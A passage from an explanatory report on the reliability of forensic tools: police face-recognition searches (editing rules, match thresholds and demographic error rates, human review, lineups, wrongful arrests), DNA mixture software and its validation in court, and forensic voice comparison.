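A security camera often damages an image in all of these ways at once, and the face may also be seen from above or in poor light. Ugail and colleagues acknowledge that real forensic images usually combine several kinds of damage that interact unpredictably. Their results make it plausible that restoration helps with a good photograph that is simply out of focus, but not that it would have made the badly pixelated still from the New York pharmacy usable.

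There are also problems with the figures. The 84.5% average includes undamaged photographs, which ArcFace always recognized, and falls to 82.3% without them. Every percentage in the breakdown by type of damage is a multiple of one twenty-first. That would be very unlikely with 3,000 people and suggests that the breakdown rests on only 21 cases. Ugail and colleagues report that 98.1% of the matches after restoration were correct, up from 87.6% before, but they do not report how many comparisons between different people these figures include. The share of correct matches depends heavily on that number, so the 98.1% figure does not show how often a restored picture would match a stranger in a large gallery.

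In an example with real footage, however, editing made the search result worse. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a search with a CCTV picture that returned the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After an AI tool enlarged and sharpened the picture, the right person no longer appeared on the candidate list. The tool had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes. This is a single case, but it is a good reason to search with the original first.

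### Which edits the rules allow

The NYPD no longer permits the edits in its old training material. Its policy *Facial Recognition* (4 February 2026) limits changes to brightness correction, cropping and rotation, and states that probe images are "never materially altered". If a picture is unsuitable, the facial recognition unit asks the investigator for another.

This restriction is fairly new. When the department issued a policy in March 2020, a privacy group complained that the policy did nothing about "the routine alteration of images in photoshop", according to Biometric Update's *NYPD's new facial recognition policy sparks immediate calls for a ban*. The rules in NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2021) did not mention editing.

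The permitted changes carry little risk because they add no new features to the face. Face search software already straightens and crops the face, so rotation and cropping mainly help it find the face. Brightening can bring out detail in a dark picture, but too much turns pale areas white and removes their detail.

Professional guidance leaves operators more freedom. *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (2024), from the standards body ASTM International, allows processing of the whole picture or particular areas, with an audit trail. It warns that the effect varies between systems and may be harmful. Lora Sims, an ASTM member, said in the announcement of the standard that "all image processing should be minimal" (ASTM International, 2024). NIST advises "extreme caution" with generative AI but does not rule it out.

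The strictest rule in this guidance applies after the search, when ASTM International requires reviewers to compare each candidate with the original picture, not the edited one. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which writes guidance for face examiners, also requires them to base their final opinion on the original.

Comparing candidates with the original photograph is a better safeguard than reviewers have after a sketch search, because the original shows the actual person sought. To pass this check, a candidate who made the list because of a pasted chin must also have eyes and a nose like the suspect's. But detectives mostly edit pictures that show too little of the face, so the original may not contain enough detail to rule the candidate out.

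## Poor images, match thresholds and human review in police face search

Even an unedited photograph of the right person can fall outside a system's validated conditions if it is dark, blurred or taken from a distance. The result then depends heavily on the match threshold and on the officer who reviews the candidates. Britain's Police National Database is a useful case because the National Physical Laboratory has tested its software, and police chiefs raised and then lowered its threshold in 2024.

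### The test of the database's software

The National Physical Laboratory reported in October 2025 on its test of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5 software. The test used the same clear photographs and gallery of about 180,000 images as the laboratory's Idemia test. With no threshold, 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches ranked the right person first, a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 99.91%. Two searches ranked the right person second, and the software could not process the remaining photograph. The testers marked the eyes by hand in 28 photographs that had produced odd results, for example because the software had not found the eyes. An operator who skips that step may get slightly less accurate results.

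The laboratory also ran 3,914 non-mated searches, in which every candidate is wrong. The table shows how the threshold affected TPIR and the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

| Match threshold | TPIR | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white people | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
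| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, 99 of every 1,000 non-mated searches for Black women would return at least one false candidate. The figure is about 0.4 for white people, or one in every 2,500 searches, and 4 for Black men. The estimate for Black women (9.9%) is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, because only 60 Black women took part. But chance cannot plausibly explain such a large difference.

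At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches, but it missed the right person in 8% of searches where that person was in the database, and in 17% of such searches for Black men. Raising the threshold replaced a disparity in false matches with one in missed matches. Missed matches do less harm to innocent people, though they may leave a crime unsolved.

### A larger gallery and poorer pictures

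The real database holds about 19 million images, roughly 105 times as many as the test gallery, so each search has many more chances of a false match. If every comparison with a stranger has the same small probability p of exceeding the threshold, then

FPIR(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

By this formula, the FPIR of 2.7% measured at a threshold of 0.8 would rise to about 94% with 19 million images. The true increase is probably smaller, because some faces have many lookalikes and others almost none, and FPIR counts a search only once however many wrong people it returns.

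The number of false matches depends on the mix of people in the database as well as its size. The test gallery had about 30,000 images from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. In the arrest figures the laboratory cites for those groups, about 69% of the people arrested are white men and 1% are Black women. If the database has similar proportions, it contains about six times as many Black women as the test gallery and over 400 times as many white men. Most false matches are between people of the same group, so the test may greatly understate false matches for white men, and the real gap between groups could be quite different from the one in the table.

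The test photographs were also of much better quality than the footage officers usually submit. Poor quality tends to lower the right person's score, so a threshold that rejects 8% of correct matches on clear photographs may reject far more on that footage.

### Why raising the threshold removed most of the leads

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that a review by the laboratory had found the software more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias. It reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of getting fewer investigative leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Council documents record the complaint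 that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit."

Neither threshold is public, and the Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which one is now in use. The Home Office's *Summary* gives a success rate of over 99% for the police setting, but that rate is consistent with any threshold under 0.8 in the table, or with no threshold.

The test results show that the threshold alone does not explain the fall. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced TPIR by only about eight percentage points. A change within that range could not have removed three quarters of the results if officers' photographs were as good as the test photographs and nearly everyone they searched for was in the database.

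The photographs may have been poor, so that the right people were in the database but their scores were below the higher threshold. Or many of the people sought may not have been in the database, in which case the old threshold was returning strangers and the new one correctly returned nobody. The following invented figures show that either could produce the same fall.

| | Poor photographs | People missing from the database |
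|---|---|---|
| Share of searches that are mated | 70% | 15% |
| Mated searches returning the right person | 80%, falling to 20% | 100%, falling to 93% |
| Non-mated searches returning someone | 0% throughout | 48%, falling to 0% |
| All searches returning a possible match | 56%, falling to 14% | 56%, falling to 14% |
| Correct leads lost per 100 searches | 42 | 1 |
| False leads avoided per 100 searches | 0 | 41 |

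The higher threshold made a useful tool much worse if the photographs were the problem, but if the people were missing from the database, it spared officers 41 false leads for each correct one it lost.

Both probably contributed. Experiments show that blur and low resolution lower the right person's score, and frequent false matches are plausible when police search a gallery of 19 million at a low threshold. The forces' complaint doesn't settle the question, because a wrong candidate also looks like a lead until someone rules that person out. The council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

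Police could find out by randomly sampling past searches, including those that returned nobody, and following up the cases that other evidence later solved. Fingerprints or DNA might establish who was in the picture. Police could then check whether that person had a custody image at the time, which would give the share of searches that were mated. Rerunning the original pictures at both thresholds would show how many correct matches the higher one removed and how many strangers the lower one returned. Solved cases may have better pictures than unsolved ones, so the analysis would need to record image quality. Researchers are developing software to predict whether a person is in the gallery, which could help with cases that remain unsolved.

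The Idemia algorithm, which is due to replace the Cognitec software, made no errors on the clear test photographs at a suitable threshold. It may also work better with poor pictures, but it cannot find someone who is not in the database. If absence from the database was the main reason for the fall, many searches will probably still return nobody, even when the new software works perfectly.

### What blur, low resolution and sunglasses do

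In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023), Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues started with police booking photographs and made the probe images steadily worse. Everyone they searched for had a photograph in the gallery, and they set no match threshold. They counted an error when someone else's photograph scored higher than the right person's.

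Such errors are rare with clear photographs. With ArcFace and the strongest blur, they occurred in over 1% of searches for both Black and white women. Shrinking the pictures from 224 by 224 pixels to 28 by 28 raised the rate for women above 10%. The rates differed much more between women and men than between Black and white people. In both experiments, the right person's scores fell, while the highest score among strangers hardly changed.

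Two of the three models the researchers tested, AdaFace and MagFace, use training methods that take image quality into account, but both showed the same pattern. The researchers gave the models faces that were already located and straightened. With real footage, the software may fail to find the face at all.

Some problems are hard for an operator to notice. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, used an app to add dark glasses to 15,088 good photographs of white women and men. They measured the change in scores with d-prime, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. In tests on women's photographs with the face recognition model AdaFace, sunglasses shifted the right person's scores by 2.7, strong blur by 2.8, and both together by 5.8.

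With sunglasses alone, the right person's scores mostly stayed above the strangers' scores. But an operator might accept a sharp picture of someone in sunglasses and reject a blurred one, even though the two are about equally hard for the software. Real sunglasses could be worse, since they lowered scores more than the digital ones did in a separate check. Adding digital sunglasses to every photograph in the gallery made the known faces more like the probe and recovered about 38% of the lost accuracy. With this method, the operator doesn't have to invent the suspect's eyes.

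In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) found that false positives were most common when images were close to their original, high quality, which seems at first to contradict the results above. They used computer-generated faces and changed the contrast, brightness, blur, resolution or head angle, one at a time. About half the people they searched for were in a gallery of 167 faces. ArcFace returned everyone whose similarity to the search image exceeded a fixed threshold. As the images got worse, it returned fewer wrong people but missed more of the right ones, especially with blur and low resolution.

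The two experiments measured different errors. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and in a clear picture the right person scores 0.7 and the closest stranger 0.52. The software returns both, and Cuellar and colleagues would count the stranger as a false positive. Bhatta and colleagues would count no error, because the right person ranks first. If blur lowers the right person's score to 0.40 and the stranger's to 0.45, neither reaches the threshold, so the false positive disappears but the search misses the right person. Without a threshold, the stranger now ranks first, which Bhatta and colleagues would count as an error.

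A poor picture is most dangerous when the operator sets no threshold or a very low one. With a higher threshold, a poor picture mainly leads to an empty list, and false matches are more likely to come from clear pictures of people who are not in the gallery. Cuellar and colleagues point out that investigators are least likely to question a result when the picture looks good.

How much false positives fall as image quality drops is less certain. Bhatta and colleagues found that blur changed strangers' match scores little, which suggests that about as many strangers would have passed a fixed threshold at any level of blur. Cuellar and colleagues used a face generator at a setting that reduces variety, so their clear faces may have looked unusually alike. Results from a gallery of 167 are also weak evidence about searches of a gallery of 19 million.

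Cuellar and colleagues argue that face recognition is still more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They cite a false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition and 0.1% for fingerprint comparison. But the face recognition figure is for a single comparison between two pictures. At that rate, a search of 19 million images would produce 19 false matches on average.

### How well people review the candidates

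Research on how well human reviewers remove the wrong candidates is not very reassuring. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2015 study in which professional face examiners compared a probe image with the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of over a million. The examiners found the right person about 70% of the time.

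That study used an older algorithm, but a better one can make the reviewer's job harder. In a 2024 comparison of older and newer algorithms, the newer ones produced lists with more convincing wrong candidates. With these lists, reviewers chose the right person less often when that person was on the list, and correctly rejected the whole list less often when the person was absent. Reviewers' errors can therefore cancel much of the benefit of a better algorithm.

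Longer candidate lists also led to more errors in another study, which gave experienced examiners lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces. With the longer lists, they raised more false alarms and made fewer correct identifications. In the search that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams, an innocent man, the Michigan State Police examiner picked the ninth of 243 candidates drawn from a gallery of about 49 million images.

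Human review is also likely to be least reliable on poor images, where the software is most error-prone, because a face recorded at 28 by 28 pixels has little detail that could rule anyone out. The officer is left with a general resemblance, which the software already used to choose the candidates. A second officer looking at the same picture has the same problem, so two careful officers can agree on the wrong person.

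### Why a witness may pick the software's lookalike

Police often put the chosen candidate's photograph in a lineup with pictures of people they know to be innocent, called fillers, and show it to a witness. Argueta and colleagues tested what happens when the candidate is innocent too, using 104 students and booking photographs of Black men. Each student learned a "culprit's" face by studying one photograph of him and then sorting eight others into pictures of him and pictures of other people. After a one-minute break, the student looked at six faces one at a time and said whether any was the culprit.

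Some lineups included the culprit. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the person ArcFace ranked as most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The five fillers stayed the same. The table shows how the students responded when the culprit was absent.

| Gallery searched | Chose the software's top match | Chose a filler | Correctly chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
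| 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

If all six faces had been equally likely to be chosen, the innocent suspect would have received about 17% of the choices. He received 20% with the two smaller galleries and 32% with the largest.

In an ordinary lineup, police suspect someone because of evidence other than his appearance. If a fingerprint leads them to an innocent man, he will usually look like the culprit only by coincidence, so the witness has a good chance of rejecting him. A face search selects a suspect because he looks like the culprit, which is much the same test the witness then applies, so even a witness with an excellent memory can choose an innocent man. After a sketch search, the error may come from the witness's memory, but a search using a photograph can lead to the wrong man even when the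 photograph and the witness's memory are both accurate.

The results also give a rough idea of how strong a witness's choice is as evidence. When the culprit was in the lineup, the students chose him 54.9% of the time. Dividing this by the rate at which they chose an innocent suspect gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a suspect is to be chosen if guilty than if innocent. The ratio is 6.7 for the smallest gallery and 2.7 for the largest. If the other evidence puts the chance of guilt at one in ten, being chosen would raise it to 43% with a ratio of 6.7, but only to 23% with a ratio of 2.7. The ratio might be lower still with galleries of tens of millions.

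The experiment was small, and its largest gallery differed from the others in more than size. It came from a later release of the photograph collection, and two of the six culprits in its lineups were different from those in the first round of the experiment. Either difference could help explain why the average similarity between the culprit and the top match rose by 0.16 when the gallery grew from 5,000 to 24,000, but by only 0.07 when it grew from 500 to 5,000.

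Argueta and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. Average confidence on a ten-point scale was 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 for the three galleries, and the difference between the smallest and the largest could easily be due to chance. The averages also include students who chose fillers, and more students chose fillers than the top match.

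### From a match to an arrest

In the Detroit case of Porcha Woodruff, police searched with a still from surveillance video and got back an old booking photograph of her. They then put an old driver's licence photograph of Woodruff in the lineup, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. The charges were dismissed.

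CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Argueta and colleagues list nine in which a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup. One was the arrest of Robert Dillon, whom police accused of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, on the other side of the state.

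ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the police application for that arrest warrant left out the low quality of the probe image and the physical differences between Dillon and the suspect. It also alleges that the application omitted a search of licence plate records, which indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county on the days around the incident. If so, the magistrate lacked the facts needed to judge how reliable the match was.

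Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who identify a suspect with face recognition may not hold a lineup unless they already have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. The witness's choice can then add to a case that does not rest only on appearance. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail on suspicion of check fraud after a detective in Florence, Kentucky, allegedly relied only on a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued, and in November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, *Osorio v. Kilmer*. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition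 Match Proceed*, 2026).

The judge also found good reason to believe that Osorio's arrest warrant would not have been issued if the detective, Ryan Kilmer, had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the judge did not decide whether the allegations are true. The judge did deny him qualified immunity at this stage, a protection that often shields officials from such lawsuits.

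The Florence police already had a policy of treating matches only as investigative leads, according to Osorio's complaint. A similar rule did not prevent an arrest in Reno, Nevada. According to a complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer testified that the match "required corroboration and there was none."

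## DNA mixture software and the limits of its validation

A forensic DNA laboratory can test how well its software works on weak samples or samples containing many people's DNA, whereas police can rarely find out how accurate a face search is on pictures as poor as the one they have. The laboratory's staff can mix the DNA of known people in chosen amounts and run the mixture through the software they use on evidence. Lawyers have disputed whether particular laboratories did this testing.

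### How the software weighs a mixture

DNA kits measure about 20 places on the genome where a short sequence repeats a number of times that varies between people. Each variant is an allele, and most people have two at each place, one from each parent. The laboratory copies the DNA and produces a chart of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly indicates how much of it is present.

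A swab from a gun or a door handle may hold DNA from several people, whose alleles show up as overlapping peaks in the test results. If someone left only a few cells, the copying process may miss one of that person's alleles (drop-out). Stray alleles can also appear (drop-in), and copying errors create small false peaks beside real ones (stutter).

Analysts used to judge by eye which alleles were present and whom they ruled out. Probabilistic genotyping software instead considers many combinations of people's possible alleles and gives more weight to those that explain the peaks well. Two widely used programs are STRmix, from a New Zealand government institute, and TrueAllele, from the US company Cybergenetics. Both report a likelihood ratio (LR), which Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for NIST, define as

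LR = Pr(E | H₁, I) / Pr(E | H₂, I).

Here E is the DNA evidence, H₁ is usually the hypothesis that the suspect contributed, and H₂ is the hypothesis that someone else did. I stands for background information and assumptions.

Suppose a swab from a victim shows alleles 11, 12, 14 and 16 at one place, and the victim has 11 and 12. If there are two contributors and no missing or stray alleles, the second person must have 14 and 16, as the suspect does. If the suspect contributed, these alleles are certain to appear, so the numerator of the LR is 1. If 10% of the population's alleles at this place are 14 and 20% are 16, an unrelated person has both with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. The LR is 1/0.04 = 25. Results from independent places multiply, so 20 places like this one would give 25²⁰, or about 10²⁸.

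The odds that the suspect contributed equal the odds before the test multiplied by the LR, so the LR alone does not give them. If 10,001 people were equally likely to have left the DNA, the odds against any one of them start at 10,000 to 1. An LR of 1,000 reduces them to 10 to 1, a 9% chance that the person left the DNA.

### What the analyst chooses

The analyst, who is the operator here, has to decide how many people contributed, how high a peak must be to count, and which two hypotheses to compare.

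The choice of hypotheses can change the LR even when the peaks stay the same. In the example above, suppose the analyst no longer assumes that the victim's DNA is present. The analyst then compares a mixture of the suspect and an unknown person with a mixture of two unknown people, and the LR falls from 25 to about 4. If the analyst still assumes the victim's DNA is present but the alternative contributor is the suspect's brother, the LR is about 3, because a brother has a 33.5% chance of having the same two alleles.

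Butler and colleagues give a fuller example, based on two places in a two-person mixture:

| Assumptions | LR |
|---|---|
| The victim's DNA is in the mixture | 4,143 |
| Nobody's DNA is assumed to be there | 2,895 |
| As above, with an allowance for shared ancestry in the population | 1,144 |
| The alternative contributor is the suspect's untested brother | 8 |

These numbers are answers to different questions, so an analyst has to choose the one that fits the case. Butler and colleagues stress that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio.

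The number of contributors can be just as uncertain. Five alleles at one place require at least three people, but four could also have left them, as Judge Sutton explains in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). In a proficiency test that Butler and colleagues describe, laboratories interpreting a four-person mixture with missing alleles put the number of contributors at three to five and reported LRs from 10² to 10²⁸. Seven results wrongly pointed away from a true contributor. The participants also used different programs and hypotheses, so the number of contributors explains only part of this spread. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of methods, notes that STRmix can now combine the results for two consecutive numbers of contributors, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one.

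A high minimum peak height, or analytical threshold, keeps out noise but also discards real alleles from someone who left little DNA.

### Two programs and one weak sample

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examines a federal case in which two programs analysed the same weak sample. Both favoured the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed to it, but STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 for that hypothesis, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. On a verbal scale that US laboratories use, 24 is "limited support" and anything over a million is "very strong support".

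Thompson traced the gap to the thresholds, the programs' modelling methods and their estimates of how much DNA each person had left. TrueAllele also used what Thompson considered an ad hoc procedure to assign likelihood ratios at some DNA locations. Thompson concluded that developers and laboratories need to test these programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) replied for TrueAllele in a commentary on Thompson's paper. They argued that the programs had simply received different data. TrueAllele models noise as well as real alleles, so it used 210 peaks, while STRmix received only the 24 peaks above a threshold of 40 fluorescence units. They also ran STRmix at other thresholds, and the table includes some of their results alongside the one from the case.

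| Threshold | Peaks used by STRmix | LR for non-contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (used in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

Changing this one setting altered the LR by a factor of about nine million. The results support the explanation that the input data caused much of the gap. They don't show that the larger numbers are more accurate, because nobody knows for certain whose DNA was in the evidence. Perlin and colleagues write that more data yielded more information, yet STRmix's result was weaker with 54 peaks than with 38. A laboratory that had validated STRmix at 40 units would have no evidence of how well it works at 10.

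In their *Commentary On* the paper, Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024), a group that includes STRmix's developer John Buckleton, also blamed the different inputs. They rejected Thompson's suggestion that analysts vary the threshold in casework. They argued that analysts can't use the size of the resulting LRs to choose between them, and can only ask whether a lower threshold adds reliable data, which most laboratories already do when they set it. This is a good reason not to pick a threshold after seeing the results, but a weaker objection to reporting the whole range of LRs, which would show a court how much the result depends on the threshold.

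In this case the two programs' results at least pointed in the same direction, and the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge. Their results don't always point the same way. Butler and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Greenspoon and others that made 152 comparisons between the two programs on mock mixtures. The LRs were at least 10,000-fold apart in 26% of comparisons, though only 9% differed in a way likely to affect the conclusion. For one four-person mixture, TrueAllele favoured exclusion by over ten million to one and STRmix favoured inclusion by over a million to one, so at least one result strongly supported the wrong conclusion.

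### Why each laboratory repeats the tests

The maker of a DNA mixture program first carries out developmental validation, testing the program on known samples to show that the method works in general. Each laboratory then carries out an internal validation with its own kits, instruments and procedures. FBI standards require the test mixtures to cover the numbers of contributors, amounts of DNA and mixing ratios that the laboratory expects in casework. The laboratory may then set limits, such as refusing mixtures that have more than four contributors or less than 100 picograms of DNA in total (a human cell contains about 6 picograms).

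Validation studies can be large. In *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke (2022) tested the program on more than 280 mixtures of DNA from two to five people. They ran more than 2,600 analyses, varying the hypotheses and the number of contributors.

In one study that Butler and colleagues review, three laboratories ran STRmix on the same data files, and over 92% of their likelihood ratios agreed to within a factor of ten. The study began after the DNA had been copied and measured, so it left out the steps in which equipment matters most. It therefore doesn't show that one laboratory's validation is enough for others using the same software.

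In another study, researchers processed the same samples on a rapid DNA machine and on standard equipment, then analysed both sets of results with the same software. For 9 of 30 samples, the LRs appeared to differ by a factor of at least ten billion. The rapid machine generally produced lower peaks, and their heights varied differently. Validation on one machine may therefore be a poor guide to results from another.

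### The limits set in 2016 and NIST's review

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several forensic methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The report distinguished foundational validity, meaning that tests have shown a method to be reliable in principle, from validity as applied, meaning that an examiner used the method reliably in a particular case.

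PCAST considered the foundational validity of probabilistic genotyping established only for a narrow range of mixtures. These had up to three contributors, with the minor contributor supplying at least 20% of the DNA and the total amount of DNA exceeding the method's minimum. PCAST wanted more published tests, especially by independent scientists, before extending that range.

Developers objected that more evidence existed. Perlin and colleagues say that PCAST received 34 validation studies of TrueAllele in 2016, seven of them in peer-reviewed papers. For STRmix, 31 laboratories pooled their internal validations of 2,825 mixtures, and *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports consistent performance across kits, instruments and mixing ratios.

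A minimum percentage is also a crude measure of difficulty. Someone who supplied 10% of a 1,000-picogram sample left 100 picograms of DNA, while someone who supplied 30% of a 50-picogram sample left only 15.

A further objection is that good software allows for weak data by moving the LR toward 1, the value at which the evidence favours neither hypothesis. Slooten, a researcher at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, argued in 2021 that poor data need not make the method unreliable, only less conclusive. This is often true, and many studies have found this trend. But in Greenspoon's four-person mixture the two programs gave strong and opposite answers, so a large LR doesn't guarantee that the software has allowed for everything that could go wrong.

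Butler and colleagues set out to judge the reliability of mixture interpretation from public data, but the 72 published studies and 20 summaries of internal validations they examined contained too little detail. The summaries often showed results only as graphs, without the individual likelihood ratios, and rarely included the number of alleles the contributors shared. Audits didn't provide the missing information, because auditors check whether a laboratory has done each required type of study, not how well the software performed. Several laboratories offered to show NIST their data privately, but the reviewers declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory.

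They concluded that no overall reliability figure can be applied to a particular case. Anyone assessing a result needs tests on known samples of similar complexity, judged by the number of contributors, the amount and condition of the DNA, the mixing ratio and the overlap between people's alleles. Good results on harder samples can also help, even if few tests match the case closely.

Very large LRs are difficult to check even with plenty of samples. If a program's LRs are correct, their average among non-contributors is 1:

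Σ Pr(E | H₂) × [Pr(E | H₁) / Pr(E | H₂)] = Σ Pr(E | H₁) = 1,

where the sum covers every possible result E. It follows that at most one non-contributor in a billion can receive an LR of a billion or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. Checking this directly would take more than a billion comparisons. Researchers can simulate the rare high-scoring profiles more efficiently, but the answer then depends partly on the simulation.

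### Court rulings on the validated range

In 2016 prosecutors in northern New York wanted to use a STRmix result against Oral Nicholas Hillary, whom they accused of murdering a 12-year-old boy. The evidence was a DNA mixture from the boy's fingernails. STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* puts the ratio of the boy's DNA to the other person's at about 100 to 1. The state police laboratory had produced the data but had never validated STRmix on its own samples.

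Buckleton, who ran the analysis, therefore took some settings from other sources. He set the drop-in rate to zero, although a higher rate would have helped the defence. He testified that validation in the laboratory itself was best practice and that he was relying on "the forgiveness of the system" to tolerate any inaccuracies.

In *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility*, Judge Felix Catena (2016) accepted that STRmix had passed developmental validation and that scientists generally considered it reliable. He still excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory had done no internal validation. He acquitted the defendant, Hillary, a month later, according to Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016).

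In the Gissantaner case, the laboratory had validated STRmix, but the parties disputed which kinds of samples its tests covered. Police in Michigan had found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate, and an analyst concluded that three people had left DNA on it. STRmix estimated that the third had contributed 7% of the DNA, or about 49 picograms, and gave a likelihood ratio (LR) of 49 million for Gissantaner being that person. That share is well below PCAST's 20% minimum.

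The trial judge excluded the evidence. According to Duke Law's *Amicus brief in Gissander* (2020), the ruling focused on the laboratory's failure to validate the software properly for such a complex sample. A federal appeals court reversed the ruling in 2021. Sutton noted that the laboratory had tested one mixture in which a person contributed 4% of the DNA and another in which a person contributed only 26 picograms. The laboratory's supplementary data included a mixture in which one person contributed 3.2% of the DNA, or 32 picograms. The opinion doesn't mention PCAST's limit.

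These tests show that the laboratory had tried samples as difficult as the one in the case, but not how often the software was wrong on them. The supplementary data lacked the LRs and false positive rates for the similar mixtures, which Sutton considered a matter for cross-examination. Sutton also cited a study in which STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of 300,000 non-contributors, with most of the errors at low LRs. That result is reassuring about ordinary errors, but it can't confirm an LR of 49 million, because even if the LRs were perfectly accurate, 300,000 non-contributors would produce on average no more than 0.006 results that high.

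Sutton found it puzzling that the trial judge had distrusted STRmix on 7% contributors when the 7% figure came from STRmix. But if the software is inaccurate on faint contributors, it may also be wrong about whether a sample falls within its validated range. Even a correct LR could not establish how the DNA reached the gun. Sutton suggested that it might have got there through a handshake between the roommates.

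The two rulings are compatible because Catena excluded a result from a laboratory with no internal validation, while the appeals court held that gaps in an existing validation were generally for the jury to weigh. STRmix has since become standard in the United States, and 89 laboratory systems used it by November 2024, according to a prosecution brief filed with the New Jersey Courts (2025).

Defendants continue to challenge the use of STRmix on complex mixtures. In a motion filed in August 2025, a New York defendant argued that scientists do not accept it for mixtures that may contain DNA from five or more people. Judge Karen Gopee refused to hold a hearing on that question and left a request for special jury instructions to the trial court.

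### Testing voice comparison under the conditions of the case

Forensic voice comparison also uses likelihood ratios, and its recordings vary in more ways than DNA samples do. In *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (2021), Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues recommend testing a system on recordings that reflect the conditions of the case, from speakers who represent the relevant population. If the unknown speaker made a short phone call from a noisy office and police interviewed the suspect in an echoing room, the test should pair short, noisy calls with interviews recorded in echoing rooms, some from the same speaker and some from different speakers.

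A common measure of the results is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

C = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-speaker pairs].

A system that always reports an LR of 1 is useless and has a log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) of 1. Good systems have a Cllr closer to 0. Confident errors raise it sharply, since an LR of 1,000 for two different speakers counts as about 10 in the average, compared with 1 for an LR of 1. A system that works well on clear recordings can have a Cllr above 1 under the conditions of a case, and the expert would then do better not to use it.

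### What other AI systems could adopt

Hospitals and police forces could test AI systems on their own scanners or cameras, as DNA laboratories do with their instruments. They could publish the range of inputs they tested and compare each new case with it. Operators could record their settings and show how other reasonable settings would change the result.

Police could also borrow the approach used for voices. They could film volunteers with the camera that recorded the suspect, at the same distance and in similar light, then measure how often a face search finds them. A single case would rarely justify the expense, but police could use tests of a common doorbell camera model in many investigations.

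Other parts of the practice depend on DNA samples being easy to make. A laboratory can mix volunteers' DNA in any ratio, dilute it and degrade it, and always know the right answer. A few quantities describe most of what makes a mixture difficult, and population genetics provides a well-tested way to estimate how often a stranger would have the same alleles. Even so, Butler and colleagues found that most proficiency tests used single-person samples or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

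Realistic tests are harder to make in other fields. Artificially blurred photographs and sketches copied from mugshots are poor substitutes for what police submit. Hospitals can delete values from old records to imitate missing data, but they have to collect cases of a rare disease as they occur, and may wait months for a reliable diagnosis.

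## Clinical images and records that differ from the test data

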